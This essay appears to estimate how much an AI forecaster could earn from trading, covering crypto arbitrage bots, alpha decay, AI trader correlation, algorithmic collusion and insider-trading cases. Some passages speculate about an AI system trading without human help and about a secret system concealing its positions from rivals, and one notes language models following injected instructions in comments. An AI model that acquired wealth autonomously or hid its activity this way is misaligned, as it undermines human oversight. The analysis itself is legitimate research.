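Bots that detect the same price difference will try to make the same trade, but only the first can profit from it. *Flash Boys 2.0* (2019) described how bots on the Ethereum blockchain competed in "priority gas auctions", raising the transaction fees they offered to have their trades processed first.

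Most bidding on Ethereum now passes through specialist firms called builders. Bots offer builders part of their profit for a good place in a block. Every 12 seconds, the network randomly picks one of the computers that maintain it, called validators, to add the next block. The validator usually chooses the block from the builder who pays it most. Competition among bots therefore moves the profit to builders, and competition among builders moves it to validators.

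In the $700 example, the winning bot has to bid slightly more than its best rival can afford.

| Most the best rival could earn from the trade | Winning bid | Winner's profit |
|---|---|---|
| $700 | about $700 | almost nothing |
| $630 | about $630 | $70 |
| $350 | about $350 | $350 |
| No rival | almost nothing | $700 |

A superior bot thus keeps only the profit from its advantage over the next-best one. It could keep nearly all the profit from trades that no rival could find, but its successful transactions would be on the public record for others to study.

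The larger profits now come from trading between blockchain exchanges and ordinary ones such as Binance. A bot buys ether on the blockchain, waits for confirmation and sells it on Binance. It can lose money if the price falls before it sells, so it needs capital, speed and a good forecast of the price over the next few seconds.

In *Measuring CEX-DEX Extracted Value and Searcher Profitability*, Wu, Sui and colleagues (2025) estimated that 19 large traders extracted $233.8 million from this arbitrage on Ethereum between August 2023 and March 2025. The traders made 7.2 million trades, averaging about $32 each before paying builders. The researchers could see only the blockchain half of each trade, so they inferred the other half from Binance prices. Three of the traders captured about three-quarters of the value, and by early 2025 the top three had 90% of the trading volume.

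Traders that worked exclusively with one builder paid it most of their gains and sometimes lost money as a result, while those that dealt with several builders kept more. Some of the exclusive traders belonged to the builder's own company, so some of these payments stayed within the same business.

Arbitrum, an Ethereum-based network, sells access to an express lane for faster transactions. *The Express Lane to Spam and Centralization* (2025) finds that profits from arbitrage within a single transaction would not cover the price of access, though profits from trading against outside exchanges could. Block building is also concentrated on Binance's own blockchain, where a small group assembles 87% of the blocks that come from builders, according to *MEV in Binance Builder* (2026).

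Solana, a faster and cheaper blockchain, has many more arbitrage opportunities, but most are tiny. Helius, a Solana services company, reported in January 2025 that bots had completed about 90 million arbitrages over the previous year. These trades made about $143 million in total, an average of $1.58 each.

AI systems can already write such bots. *EVAGE* (2026) describes agents that devise and adapt MEV strategies, but its test of one strategy assumes unlimited free capital and no competing bots. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes such potential profit from the amount traders capture. It cites an estimate of about $675 million captured from arbitrage and related strategies on Ethereum before September 2022, when the network replaced its miners with validators. Some of that came from "sandwich" attacks, in which a bot buys just before a customer's large purchase and sells just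 after it, so the customer pays more.

### What else made people rich

Little of the wealth in the best-known crypto fortunes came from arbitrage. Fisher cites a Forbes estimate that Bankman-Fried was worth $24 billion in 2022, more than 1,000 times what the Japanese trade had earned. Most of that wealth was his stake in FTX and related assets, whose value depended on investors' optimism about crypto. Bloomberg reports that Alameda also made about $1 billion in 2021, but that was a boom year for cryptocurrencies.

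Fraud kept the business going. FTX's co-founder Gary Wang testified that Alameda was using FTX customers' money by late 2019 or early 2020, when FTX's trading revenue could no longer cover its losses (Fortune, 2023). American regulators alleged that Alameda took $8 billion from customers and could trade faster than anyone else on FTX (FXStreet, 2022). FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later.

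Others became rich by theft or by creating a currency and selling it to the public. In February 2025, hackers whom the FBI linked to North Korea stole about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit. The same month, Argentina's president promoted a new token, LIBRA. Insiders reportedly took out about $100 million within hours, and the price collapsed. The boundary between trading and theft is sometimes unclear. American prosecutors accused two brothers of taking $25 million from Ethereum trading bots in about 12 seconds, but their 2025 trial ended without a verdict.

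Many more people owned bitcoin while it rose than practised arbitrage. An investor who put $10 million into it at the start of 2017 could have had nearly $200 million in December. By the end of February 2018 the price had fallen by about half from its December peak. Someone who correctly predicted the rise would deserve credit for forecasting, but many early buyers had no better forecast than those who bought at the peak.

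### First capital or a decisive fortune?

The estimates for Ethereum and Solana total roughly $290 million a year, or $800,000 a day, before the Ethereum traders pay builders. That would be a 2% daily return on $40 million. Crypto markets never close, so the $10 million account growing at 2% a day would reach $40 million after about 70 days, and it could not sustain that rate any longer even if it captured the entire amount. Other blockchains and exchanges would add to the total, but even if it were ten times as large, the account could not keep growing at 2% a day beyond $400 million.

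A market like bitcoin's in 2017 would offer more for a short time. Even if one trader had captured the entire $2 billion that Makarov and Schoar estimated, it would have needed another $40 million the next day to keep growing at 2% a day, just as the price gaps were closing. The trader could have put more money into betting on the price of bitcoin, but large trades would have moved that price. Buying 10,000 bitcoins in a day, then worth about $100 million, typically raised it by almost 4%.

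A trader in a new market of this kind could plausibly turn a few hundred thousand dollars into tens of millions within months, and Alameda came close to doing this. An AI system acting without human help would have the most trouble profiting from the largest price gaps, because it would need a person to open a bank account. It could trade on a blockchain without a bank account, but it would have to outbid other bots.

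## How competitors erode an edge

Bots on Ethereum lose most of their gains within seconds to rivals that detect the same price gap. Most trading edges fade more slowly, in a process economists call alpha decay, as other traders find the same pattern and move prices by trading on it.

Kyle's model of insider trading shows how much a single rival can cost. In the earlier example with one round of trading, an insider earned $5 million on average. If n traders have the same information and each maximises its own profit, the model gives:

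combined profit = $10 million × √n / (n + 1)

| Traders with the same information | Combined profit | Profit for each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5 million | $5 million |
| 2 | $4.7 million | $2.4 million |
| 10 | $2.9 million | $290,000 |
| 100 | $1 million | $9,900 |

The first rival reduces the traders' combined profit by only 6% but cuts the original trader's profit by more than half. Craig Holden and Avanidhar Subrahmanyam showed in 1992 that profits fall further if the rivals can trade many times before the news comes out. Each hurries to trade before the others, so almost all of their information reaches the price immediately.

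### What happened to published patterns

The best evidence on alpha decay comes from patterns that academics have published. *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (McLean and Pontiff, 2016) tracked 97 predictors of American share returns from 80 studies. For each predictor, it measured the return from buying the fifth of shares with the highest predicted returns and selling short the fifth with the lowest.

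In the periods the original researchers studied, the average return was 0.58% a month. It was 26% lower between the end of those periods and publication, and 58% lower after publication.

Studies were published an average of 56 months after their data ended, and this gap made it possible to separate false patterns from the effect of readers' trading. A pattern that was only a fluke should vanish as soon as the original data end, before most traders can read about it. Some traders will have seen early drafts, so the 26% decline during this gap is an upper limit on this kind of error, and the other 32 percentage points are a minimum estimate of the effect of publication.

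Trading also became cheaper over these decades, which could have weakened every pattern whether or not anyone published it. To allow for this, McLean and Pontiff compared each predictor with the average of all the predictors in the same month, and still found a decline of 53% after publication. Trading volume and short selling also increased in the affected shares, as would be expected if readers were trading on the research. The exact split is less certain, because in McLean and Pontiff's 2013 draft, which covered 82 predictors, the two declines were only about 10% and 35%.

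In the first two years after publication, returns were no further below their original level than they had been just before publication. In the third and fourth years they were more than 70% below that level, though estimates for single years are noisy.

More recent results are worse for anyone hoping to trade on published research. Chen and Welch (2026), in *What Useful Alphas?*, examined about 200 published patterns and give these median monthly returns before trading costs:

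| | All shares | Larger companies only |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2005 | 0.48% | 0.26% |
| After 2005 | 0.19% | 0.07% |

Even the 0.07% may be luck. If no pattern worked, chance alone would give the patterns' t-statistics (average return divided by its standard error) a variance of about 1. Among larger companies after 2005, the variance was 1.09, so only about 8% of the variation between patterns reflected real differences in returns. Adjusting for luck reduced the best pattern's return from 0.66% a month to 0.06%.

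Chen and Welch divide their data by calendar date rather than by when each pattern was published, so they cannot separate the decline caused by readers trading on the research from the decline caused by cheaper, faster trading. They accept that most of the patterns were once real.

In *Anomalies across the Globe* (2020), Heiko Jacobs and Sebastian Müller studied 241 patterns in 39 countries and found a reliable decline after publication only in the United States. They suggest that obstacles to trading across borders kept arbitrageurs out of other markets. If so, publication destroys a pattern only if traders can also put money into it.

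Signals do decay in other large markets, however. *AlphaAgent* (2025) reports that several standard signals for medium-sized Chinese companies lost almost all their predictive power over five years. The correlation between their forecasts and later returns fell from 0.022–0.036 to about zero. The correlation for signals devised by the AlphaAgent system stayed at about 0.02, but its developers ran that test themselves.

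### A race for the same prize

In high-frequency trading, competition has had a different effect. Futures on the S&P 500 trade in Chicago, and shares in a fund that tracks the same index trade in New York. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2013; final version 2015) studied the gaps between these two prices. The prices move together over minutes but not over a few milliseconds, so a fast trader can buy whichever asset has not yet risen and sell the other.

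Traders can profit when the price of S&P 500 futures briefly diverges from the price of a fund that tracks the same index. "The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race" (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) reports that the typical gap lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011. The profit on a typical trade hardly changed. Total profits averaged about $75 million a year and depended mainly on market volatility.

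Their model explains why extra speed did not reduce the available profit. One firm posts quotes, and several others wait to trade against any that become outdated. When the price in Chicago jumps, they all see it at the same moment. The quoting firm tries to cancel its quotes while the others try to trade against them, and the exchange processes the messages one at a time. With ten equally fast firms, the quoting firm cancels in time only one time in ten. If all ten become twice as fast, its chances stay the same.

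Firms therefore keep buying faster equipment until its total cost uses up the prize. If the prize is $75 million a year and the equipment costs each firm $7.5 million, ten firms can take part and none makes a profit. In 2010, a $300 million private investment paid for a cable that shortened the round trip between Chicago and New York by about 3 milliseconds (Romero 2015, *The Need for (Trading) Speed*). By 2015, the most common race in London lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second, according to Aquilina and colleagues.

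In this case the profit survived competition and went to whoever was fastest. A better forecaster has no natural advantage in speed, because even light takes almost 4 milliseconds to travel from Chicago to New York. But a system that could predict the Chicago price 10 milliseconds ahead could trade in New York before the fastest rival, even with slower equipment.

### Do AI traders act alike?

Traders who use similar AI models may reach similar conclusions, which would make their shared edge disappear sooner. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios. They removed the part of each model's trades that responded to the gap between price and true value, then measured how closely the remaining parts matched. If these have variance s² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the average across N models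 is:

variance = (1 − ρ)s²/N + ρs²

Adding more models shrinks the first term but not the second. In the experiment, one model had a variance of 0.021, and the variance of the average could not fall below 0.010, however many models were included. An unlimited number of these models would therefore be about as diverse as two independent traders.

More capable models were more alike, even when different companies had built them. This evidence is only suggestive, because the 21 pairs come from just seven models, so each model appears in several pairs. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites a study with a similar result, in which ten AI forecasters in a prediction market were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones.

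Ross and colleagues also simulated markets in which language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random. When the models received the share's true value, their trades pushed the price towards it. When every model also received comments claiming that this value was 25% to 30% too high, pricing errors grew to between five and seven times those of the random traders. The comments included an instruction to use the lower value, so part of the error came from the models following it.

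Regulators have warned about the same problem, with less direct evidence. In October 2024 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) reported that AI-driven exchange-traded funds replaced their holdings about once a month, while typical actively managed share funds took more than a year. The AI-driven funds traded even more during the turmoil of March 2020, which the IMF saw as a sign that they might sell together in a crisis. The following month, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, warned that widespread use of the same models and data could make trading more correlated, but neither body showed that AI had caused a crash.

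Traders using similar models would compete away the profit from whatever those models could all predict, but they would also make the same mistakes. A forecaster that did not share those mistakes could profit from them, and could make more as more money followed the common models.

### Can AI traders learn to share profits?

Rivals with the same information would earn more if they all traded less, because smaller orders move the price less. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) found that simple learning programs can come to trade this way without communicating.

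In their simulation, two programs learn an asset's value in each round and choose how much to trade. Each keeps an estimate of the long-run profit from every possible order in every situation. After each round, it updates the estimate for the order it chose:

new estimate = 99% × old estimate + 1% × (profit + 95% × best estimate for the next situation)

The programs try random orders often at first and more rarely later, until each settles on a strategy. They ended up colluding in two different ways:

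- When there was little random trading and many investors ignored short-term news, the programs punished each other. If the price moved so far that one of them had probably traded too much, both traded aggressively for about two rounds. This threat made restraint worthwhile. When the researchers hid the previous price from the programs, the collusion disappeared.
- When there was a lot of random trading, bad luck taught the programs to hold back. A large order sometimes lost so much that a program stopped trying it and never discovered that it was profitable on average. Both programs earned more because both had made this mistake.

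With little random trading, profits were about 10% above the competitive level. The most that two traders could gain by colluding is about 12.5%, if the price responds to orders in a fixed way. For n traders, the formula is:

collusive profit / competitive profit = (n + 1)² / 4n

Ten traders could triple their profits by colluding, but collusion weakened in the simulations as the number of traders grew. The programs needed between 20 million and 50 billion rounds before their behavior stabilized. At one round a second, that is at least three years of ordinary trading days. Firms can train programs much faster in simulated markets, but those programs would then have to cooperate with rivals' programs trained elsewhere.

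In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) tested collusion by copying a running market and forcing one program to trade more in the copy. The other program did not respond, and the program forced to cheat gained 23% of a normal round's profit. With less random trading, the rival responded weakly, but cheating was still profitable. These results support faulty learning more than punishment as the explanation for collusion. GPT-5.5, the most advanced model they tested in trading, traded at almost exactly the competitive level.

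Brown (2025) objects in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* to using the word "collusion" when there is no agreement or intent. This matters for the law but not for the size of the profits. A more serious limit is that the two programs were equally well informed. A forecaster with much better information would have little reason to share its profits with weaker rivals. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making* (Wang, Ventre and Polukarov, 2025) describes a self-interested program that instead won most of the business from its competitors.

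### Who can afford to compete

Trading firms are already spending heavily to keep up with advances in AI. Hedgeweek's *Quant hedge funds expand AI research investment amid intensifying talent war* (October 2026) reports first-year pay of $450,000 to $650,000 for people with machine-learning doctorates, and up to $800,000 for some. Qube Research & Technologies sponsors more than 70 doctoral and postdoctoral researchers, and several other firms have set up AI laboratories.

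The largest trading firms can easily afford to hire more researchers. A hundred at $550,000 each would cost $55 million a year, less than 1% of what Hudson River Trading earned in one quarter of 2026. Researchers also carry knowledge between firms. Hudson River has lost staff to OpenAI, while former Google DeepMind scientists have joined Jump Trading and Citadel Securities. An AI developer that found a large trading edge would therefore face rivals who could understand its methods and pay to copy them.

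It is less clear whether cheap AI models help newcomers. JP Morgan Asset Management thinks that AI-assisted coding and rented computing power have lowered the barriers to entry, but the managers quoted in Hedgeweek's *No, AI isn't lowering the barrier to entry for quant hedge funds* disagree. Amadeo Alentorn of Jupiter Asset Management says his team has collected live data for 20 years, including records of its own trading costs that nobody else can buy. Chris Taylor, a partner at a London trading firm, says AI models are poor at finding new trading ideas because their training data contain few good examples.

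Established managers benefit from saying that newcomers cannot compete, and a more capable model might not need many examples. The point about private data is stronger, because a newcomer can rent the same model as a large fund but not that fund's trading records. Simonian (2026), in *The Algorithmic Market Hypothesis*, similarly expects AI to narrow the gap in analysing public information while possibly widening the advantage of firms that combine it with private data.

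### How long would a lead last?

In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI put open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, about four months behind the best models. If trading skill followed the same pattern, rivals could match a leading forecaster within four months. Past trading edges have lasted for very different lengths of time:

| Edge | How long it lasted |
|---|---|
| Bitcoin price gaps between countries | Less than two days on average |
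| Alameda's trade with Japan | A few weeks |
| GPT-4's reading of headlines | Sharpe ratio fell by about 80% in a little over two years |
| Published share patterns | Returns fell by more than half after publication |
| Medallion | At least three decades |

How long a lead lasts matters most to a forecaster that starts with little money. The next table compares the $10 million account growing at 2% a day with a trader that starts with about $13 billion. It assumes neither can earn more than $66 billion a year, ten times Medallion's average profit on $10 billion.

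| Length of lead | Profit starting from $10 million | Profit starting from $13 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Four months | $43 million | $22 billion |
| One year | $1.5 billion | $66 billion |
| Two years | $50 billion | $132 billion |

With a four-month lead, the small account would lose its advantage long before its trades became large enough to move prices much. The same lead could be worth billions to a company that already had the capital to trade on it.

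The four-month estimate may be too short, because a rival that downloads an equally good model still needs data, trading systems, lenders and enough confidence to bet heavily on its forecasts. Investors took years to fully exploit published patterns, although anyone could read how they worked. AI systems could do much of this work faster, but they could not make a counterparty open an account or recreate 20 years of private records.

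The leader would also keep improving. If rivals always stayed four months behind, its lead would be permanent rather than end after four months. It would stop profiting from each pattern as rivals learned to find it, but by then it could have found the next. Its income would depend on how much a forecaster could earn from being four months ahead, as the winner's income in high-frequency trading depends on being slightly faster than everyone else.

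I estimate that a single pattern discovered by AI would stay valuable for a few months to two years. Simple price gaps would disappear sooner, and patterns that need private data would last longer.

### A secret system far ahead of its rivals

A developer might keep its best forecaster secret and be years ahead of everyone else. Epoch's figure would be a poor guide to that lead, because it compares models that outsiders can test. Rivals often learn from a released model by studying its answers, but they could not do this with a system that only placed trades.

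The evidence on published patterns supports this possibility. The average pattern kept at least 74% of its return between the end of the original study's data and publication, a period that averaged almost five years. Medallion's secrecy may have helped its edge last much longer.

A trade also reveals much less than a published paper. If a secret system works out from thousands of documents that a share is underpriced and buys it, other traders learn from the rising price only that the share may be worth more, not which documents mattered or how to find another underpriced share. If the system spread its purchases across thousands of companies and stayed below 0.1% of the trading in each, rivals would have very little to copy.

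But secrets can leak through people as well as through trades. Jane Street, for example, sued two of its former traders and their new employer, Millennium, over its Indian strategies. A small team running an AI system would have fewer people who could take its secrets to a rival, though a thief could copy the system itself. Rivals could also find the same patterns independently, especially if capable models tend to analyze data in similar ways.

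Secrecy would become harder to maintain as the system's positions grew. If the system limited itself to 0.1% of trading in a share market with $1 trillion in daily volume, it could trade $1 billion a day. At an average profit of 1% per trade after costs, it would earn $10 million a day, or about $2.5 billion a year. This would make its owner very rich, but earning $250 billion a year at the same margin would require a tenth of all share trading, which would be far too much to hide.

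## Whether the evidence applies to a predictor far beyond human level

Almost all the evidence on beating the market comes from human traders, or from programs that forecast no better than the best of them. A system far beyond human level might face the same obstacles, or it might get past many of them easily. Which is more likely depends on how much of what moves prices can be predicted at all, and on how much money the few people with such foresight have made from it.

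### Efficient relative to whom?

Yudkowsky and Soares's *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence* makes the main argument for discounting the human record, which is that markets are efficient only relative to particular traders. The record of Renaissance's Medallion fund suggests that the markets most fund managers failed to beat were not efficient relative to Renaissance.

This relative standard is also hard for an AI to meet. According to Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an agent that is efficient relative to humanity must always be able to learn a model at least as accurate as any that a person or institution uses. A system that forecast most shares better than the market would still fall short if it lost money trading against an executive who knew that her company's merger was about to collapse.

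*A Computational View of Market Efficiency* (Jasmina Hasanhodzic, Andrew Lo and Emanuele Viola, 2011) defines a similar idea mathematically. A market is efficient with respect to a given amount of memory or computing time if no strategy using no more than that amount can make a profit.

Suppose a share rises for two days, falls for two days and repeats this pattern forever. A trader who remembers only yesterday's move can't predict today's better than chance, because a rise and a fall are equally likely after either move. If the trader remembers the last two days, they can forecast every move, because each move is the opposite of the one two days earlier.

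In their model, traders' orders also move prices. When traders with short memories exploit the patterns they can see, they may create longer patterns that let a trader with more memory earn more than was possible before. If real markets work this way, human traders may have spent decades removing simple patterns and leaving complicated ones behind. The model shows only that this can happen, not how much money is involved.

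Philip Maymin makes a bolder claim in *Markets Are Efficient If and Only If P = NP* (2011). "P = NP" is the conjecture that a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solution it can quickly check, and most computer scientists think it is false. It is easy to check whether a trading rule would have made money on past prices, but hard to find the best rule, because the number of possible patterns grows exponentially with their length. If each price change is a rise, a fall or no change, there are 59,049 possible sequences of ten changes and about 7 × 10²³ sequences of 50. Maymin concludes that traders can't have found every profitable pattern, so prices probably don't reflect all the information in past prices.

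His argument gives less reason to expect an AI to profit than it seems to. A system with a million times as much computing power could extend an exhaustive search by only 12 or 13 price changes, and many of the patterns it found would be flukes. A clever system might find good patterns without checking every possible one, but the theorem does not show how many good patterns exist or how much they would earn.

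### How far ahead anyone can see

The opposing argument is that much of the future may be unpredictable for any mind. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, calls the room for improvement above human performance "headroom". Noughts and crosses has none, because people already play it perfectly. Forecasting chaotic systems such as the weather may have little, because tiny measurement errors grow until they ruin the forecast. Grace guesses that there is a lot of headroom in the tasks that matter, but says this isn't obvious.

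She also points out that a player who beats everyone in a zero-sum contest still can't win more than was there at the start. By Sharpe's arithmetic, beating the market is zero-sum, although the amount at stake is much larger than what traders win today.

Barak and Edelman argue in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* that the value of superior intelligence shrinks as the forecasting horizon lengthens. Beyond some point, even a very sophisticated model does no better than a simple rule of thumb. This can happen when errors grow quickly. If the error in a forecast doubles every week, and the forecast is useless once the error reaches 50%, then halving the initial error keeps the forecast useful for only one more week.

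| Error at the start | Weeks until the forecast is useless |
|---|---|
| 1% | 5.6 |
| 0.1% | 9.0 |
| 0.01% | 12.3 |

Each tenfold improvement in measurement accuracy lets a forecaster see 3.3 weeks further ahead, so they would need data a thousand times as accurate to see about ten weeks further.

This argument counts more against slow strategies than fast ones. Barak and Edelman themselves expect AI to have its greatest advantage in short-term tasks, and they include choosing shares for the coming week among these. An extra three weeks of foresight would also be extremely valuable to a trader. It is more doubtful that AI could make the year-ahead forecasts needed to earn the $55 billion a year in the earlier estimate.

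Critics reply that the argument misapplies chaos theory. Chaos erases information about the starting point in systems that stay within a fixed range of states, whereas technology and the economy keep growing. This is a fair objection to a general claim about planning, but it matters less for trading, because share prices already reflect growth that everyone can see. A trader therefore needs to foresee departures from the trend.

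In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala (2017) accepts that prediction has limits but sees no reason to think that humans are close to them. The size of the birth canal and the brain's energy consumption have constrained human intelligence, and neither has anything to do with how predictable the world is.

His best evidence comes from a forecasting tournament run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues. The best volunteers, known as superforecasters, predicted political events 300 days ahead more accurately than other participants did 100 days ahead, probably without considering vastly more factors. But they competed against other volunteers rather than a market price, and did not need to find a counterparty.

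Sotala also reports a less encouraging view from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein. They say that forecasts of individual share prices have practically no validity, meaning that the available clues have no stable relationship with what happens next. Sotala replies that weather forecasting was also mostly guesswork until better theory made it reliable.

The comparison with weather is imperfect because forecasting a storm does not change its course, whereas traders destroy the value of any clue they understand by acting on it. We would therefore expect Kahneman and Klein's observation in an efficient market even if a much better mind could predict prices well, so it does not show where the ultimate limit on prediction lies.

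That limit greatly affects potential profit. The next table uses a share with monthly volatility of 10% and starts from an out-of-sample R² of 0.4%, the score of the best neural network in Gu, Kelly and Xiu's study. It assumes that the square-root law of price impact holds at every order size, that the forecaster has enough capital and that nobody reacts to its trades.

| Highest achievable R² | Typical monthly edge | Best possible profit, compared with the first row |
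|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 0.5% | 1 |
| 1% | 0.8% | 4 times |
| 10% | 2.5% | 125 times |
| 50% | 5.6% | 1,400 times |

These assumptions would fail long before the last row, because the orders would be very large. But even an increase from 1% to 10% could turn a good hedge fund into the most profitable trader in history.

### What moves prices?

Two well-known studies suggest that news does not cause most price movements. If it did, the limit would depend mainly on how well a system could predict the news.

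Richard Roll's *R²* (1988) tried to explain the returns of large American companies, with hindsight, from the movements of the whole market, of other shares in the same industry and of broad economic influences. On average, these explained only about 35% of the variation in monthly returns and 20% in daily returns. The explained share hardly changed when Roll left out days with news reports about the company, although it should have risen if company news caused most of the remaining variation.

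In *What Moves Stock Prices?* (1989), David Cutler, James Poterba and Lawrence Summers found it hard to attribute more than a third of the variation in the returns of the market as a whole to economic news. Many of the largest daily movements since the Second World War had no obvious cause. On 3 September 1946 the market fell by 6.7%, and the press could find no basic reason for it. The market fell less, by 2.8%, on the day of President Kennedy's assassination.

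Better methods of identifying relevant news have since weakened Roll's result. *Which News Moves Stock Prices?* (Boudoukh, Feldman, Kogan and Richardson, 2013) used software to separate relevant stories from the many articles that merely mentioned a company. General market movements explained about 16% of the variation in a share's returns on days with relevant news, compared with 33% on other days. News therefore matters more than Roll could detect, but much of the movement on days without relevant news remains unexplained.

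Those unexplained movements could limit a superior forecaster or make it rich, depending on their cause. Suppose a share falls by 3% on a day without news:

- If one owner happened to need cash, perhaps nobody could have foreseen the fall. A forecaster who recognised the cause afterwards could still buy the share and profit when the price recovered.
- If someone sold because of private information, the new price may be right. A forecaster could have profited only by working out the same information earlier.
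- If many funds sold because their risk limits forced them to, a system with a good model of those funds might have predicted the selling.

Some evidence suggests that large price movements without news build up gradually. Riccardo Marcaccioli, Jean-Philippe Bouchaud and Michael Benzaquen (2022) matched news to price jumps in about 300 shares. Volatility rose abruptly when news arrived, but it grew at an accelerating rate before jumps without news. A forecaster could use this pattern to anticipate a large movement, but not its direction.

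Unexplained movements can also leave prices wrong for a long time. In 1986 the economist Fischer Black suggested defining an efficient market as one in which prices are between half and twice the true value, and he thought almost all markets met that standard at least 90% of the time. If he was right, a better predictor could find huge mispricings. But if a share is worth 30% more than its price and the price takes five years to correct, the buyer gains only about 5.4% a year above the ordinary return. An investor who found such errors would do very well, but would need leverage or faster corrections to come close to 2% a day.

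### Trading on tomorrow's front page

Nobody has tested a superhuman forecaster, but a few people have traded with advance knowledge of the news. *When a Crystal Ball Isn't Enough to Make You Rich* (2024) describes an experiment in which the investment firm Elm Wealth gave 118 young adults, mostly graduate finance students, $50 each. They saw the front page of the *Wall Street Journal*, with reports of market movements blacked out, and then traded at prices from almost two days before its publication.

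The game covered 15 volatile days between 2008 and 2022, most of them chosen because of an employment report or a central bank announcement. Players could bet on or against American shares and 30-year government bonds, with leverage of up to 50 times in each.

| Players | Correct direction | Change in money |
|---|---|---|
| 118 students | 51.5% | average gain of 3.2% |
| About 1,500 people playing online for fun | not reported | median loss of about 30% |
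| Five experienced traders | 63% | average gain of 130%, median 60% |

The students' predictions were little better than chance. They were right on 56% of their bond trades but only 48% of their share trades, and they bet more on shares. About one in six lost everything, often after using far too much leverage. The students' average gain is slightly misleading, because Elm Wealth capped payouts at $100 and a fifth of the students reached the cap.

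The five experienced traders, who included the founder of a large hedge fund and the head of trading at a major bank, all made money. They skipped about a third of the opportunities and bet heavily when they felt sure. Elm Wealth credits their bet sizing more than their forecasts, but the forecasts were impressive too. They called the direction correctly 63% of the time, which takes an R² of about 16% if returns follow a bell curve. That is 40 times the R² of Gu, Kelly and Xiu's network, though the network forecast returns over months rather than single days.

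Five traders are a tiny sample, and they all bet on the same 15 days. They had probably been working in markets on some of those days and may have remembered what happened. But the gap between their results and the students' suggests that interpreting news takes skill. A system that understood markets better than these traders might profit much more from the same front page.

Six online players replayed the game until they knew all the answers, then used maximum leverage to multiply their money 70,575-fold. At that rate, $10 million would become about $706 billion in 15 days. Gains this large were possible because the game left out price impact, trading costs and the need for someone to take the other side of each trade.

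### Stolen earnings reports

Criminals have tried something similar with real money. Between 2010 and 2015, hackers based in Ukraine broke into newswire companies and copied more than 100,000 press releases before publication. They passed the earnings reports to traders, who often had less than an hour to use them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main American markets regulator, put the profits at more than $100 million.

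The traders' success helped investigators trace them. The SEC found that their bets moved from one newswire's clients to another's as the hackers lost access to the first newswire and gained access to the second.

A later group worked for Vladislav Klyushin, the owner of a Moscow technology company. The group stole earnings reports from two firms that help companies file documents with the SEC, and made about $93 million between January 2018 and September 2020. The SEC noticed that the group's trades were concentrated among those two firms' clients, and calculated that the odds of this happening by chance were less than one in a trillion. Swiss police arrested Klyushin in 2021, and an American jury convicted him two years later.

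Prosecutors said that Klyushin's group earned a return of more than 900%, while the market returned about 25%. A tenfold increase over that period is about a third of 1% per trading day. Even with stolen information, the group grew its money at only about a sixth of the rate in the $10 million example.

Pat Akey, Vincent Grégoire and Charles Martineau found in *Price Revelation from Insider Trading* (2022) that the traders in the newswire ring used the wording of the releases as well as the profit figures. Their trading also revealed some of the information to the market, so about 15% more of the earnings news reached prices before publication and market makers widened their spreads. Elm Wealth notes that the traders were still wrong fairly often, because a company can report good profits and disappoint investors who expected better.

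Ordinary insiders earn more on each tip. In *Information Networks* (2017), Kenneth Ahern examined American cases involving 622 people who traded on inside information. Their average return was about 35% over 21 days, and together they made $928 million, or about $1.5 million each. If those are trading days, a return of 2% a day would have compounded to 52% over the same period. To earn that, a forecaster without inside information would have to outperform the average insider in these cases, and do so continuously rather than only when a tip arrived.

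Such knowledge could be worth more than the criminals in these cases made from it. They had limited capital, saw only some companies' news and had to hide what they were doing. They were also the ones who got caught, perhaps because they were greedy or careless.

A rough calculation gives a higher figure for a lawful forecaster. Suppose it knew how every share would react to its company's four earnings reports a year, with a typical movement of 5%. It buys or sells short 10% of a day's volume before each report and reverses the trade afterwards. By the square-root law, with a daily volatility of 2%, trading costs would take about 0.8 percentage points of the 5%. In a market where investors trade $1 trillion a day, the forecaster would make:

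$1 trillion × 4 reports × 10% × 4.2% = about $17 billion a year

That is two and a half times what Medallion would earn on $10 billion at its average return before fees. The account growing at 2% a day would reach this profit after about 14 months. Like the perfect-foresight calculation, the figure assumes other traders would ignore someone who was always right, but market makers reacted to the newswire ring at a tiny fraction of this size.

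### Selling forecasts and services

A company with an exceptional forecasting system could sell the forecasts, or the system's work more generally, instead of using the system to trade.

A company with little capital can profit from its customers' money by selling them forecasts. But, as in Kyle's model, the information loses value as more people trade on it. Anat Admati and Paul Pfleiderer showed in 1986 that a seller may therefore do better by adding noise to the information, so that customers reveal less of it through their trades. The company might also manage customers' money for a fee, as hedge funds do.

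A superior forecaster could attract that money quickly. A fund's average return takes about (2 / Sharpe ratio)² years to reach two standard errors above zero. That is 16 years for a fund with a Sharpe ratio of 0.5, but less than five months for one with a ratio of 3.2. Investors would probably want a longer record, especially after the collapse of a fund like Situational Awareness, but they would not have to wait decades.

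AI companies already earn more from services than almost any trading firm does from markets. Axios's *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (September 2026) cites unnamed sources, and Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (August 2026) relies on a single source, so both figures are uncertain. If they are right, OpenAI and Anthropic together take in about $135 billion a year, compared with about $64 billion for Jane Street, Hudson River Trading and Citadel Securities in 2025.

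However, not all of the AI companies' revenue is profit, because they spend enormous sums on computing. If they kept 20% of it, they would earn a combined $27 billion a year. Hudson River made $7.4 billion in one quarter, so trading may well be more profitable for its size.

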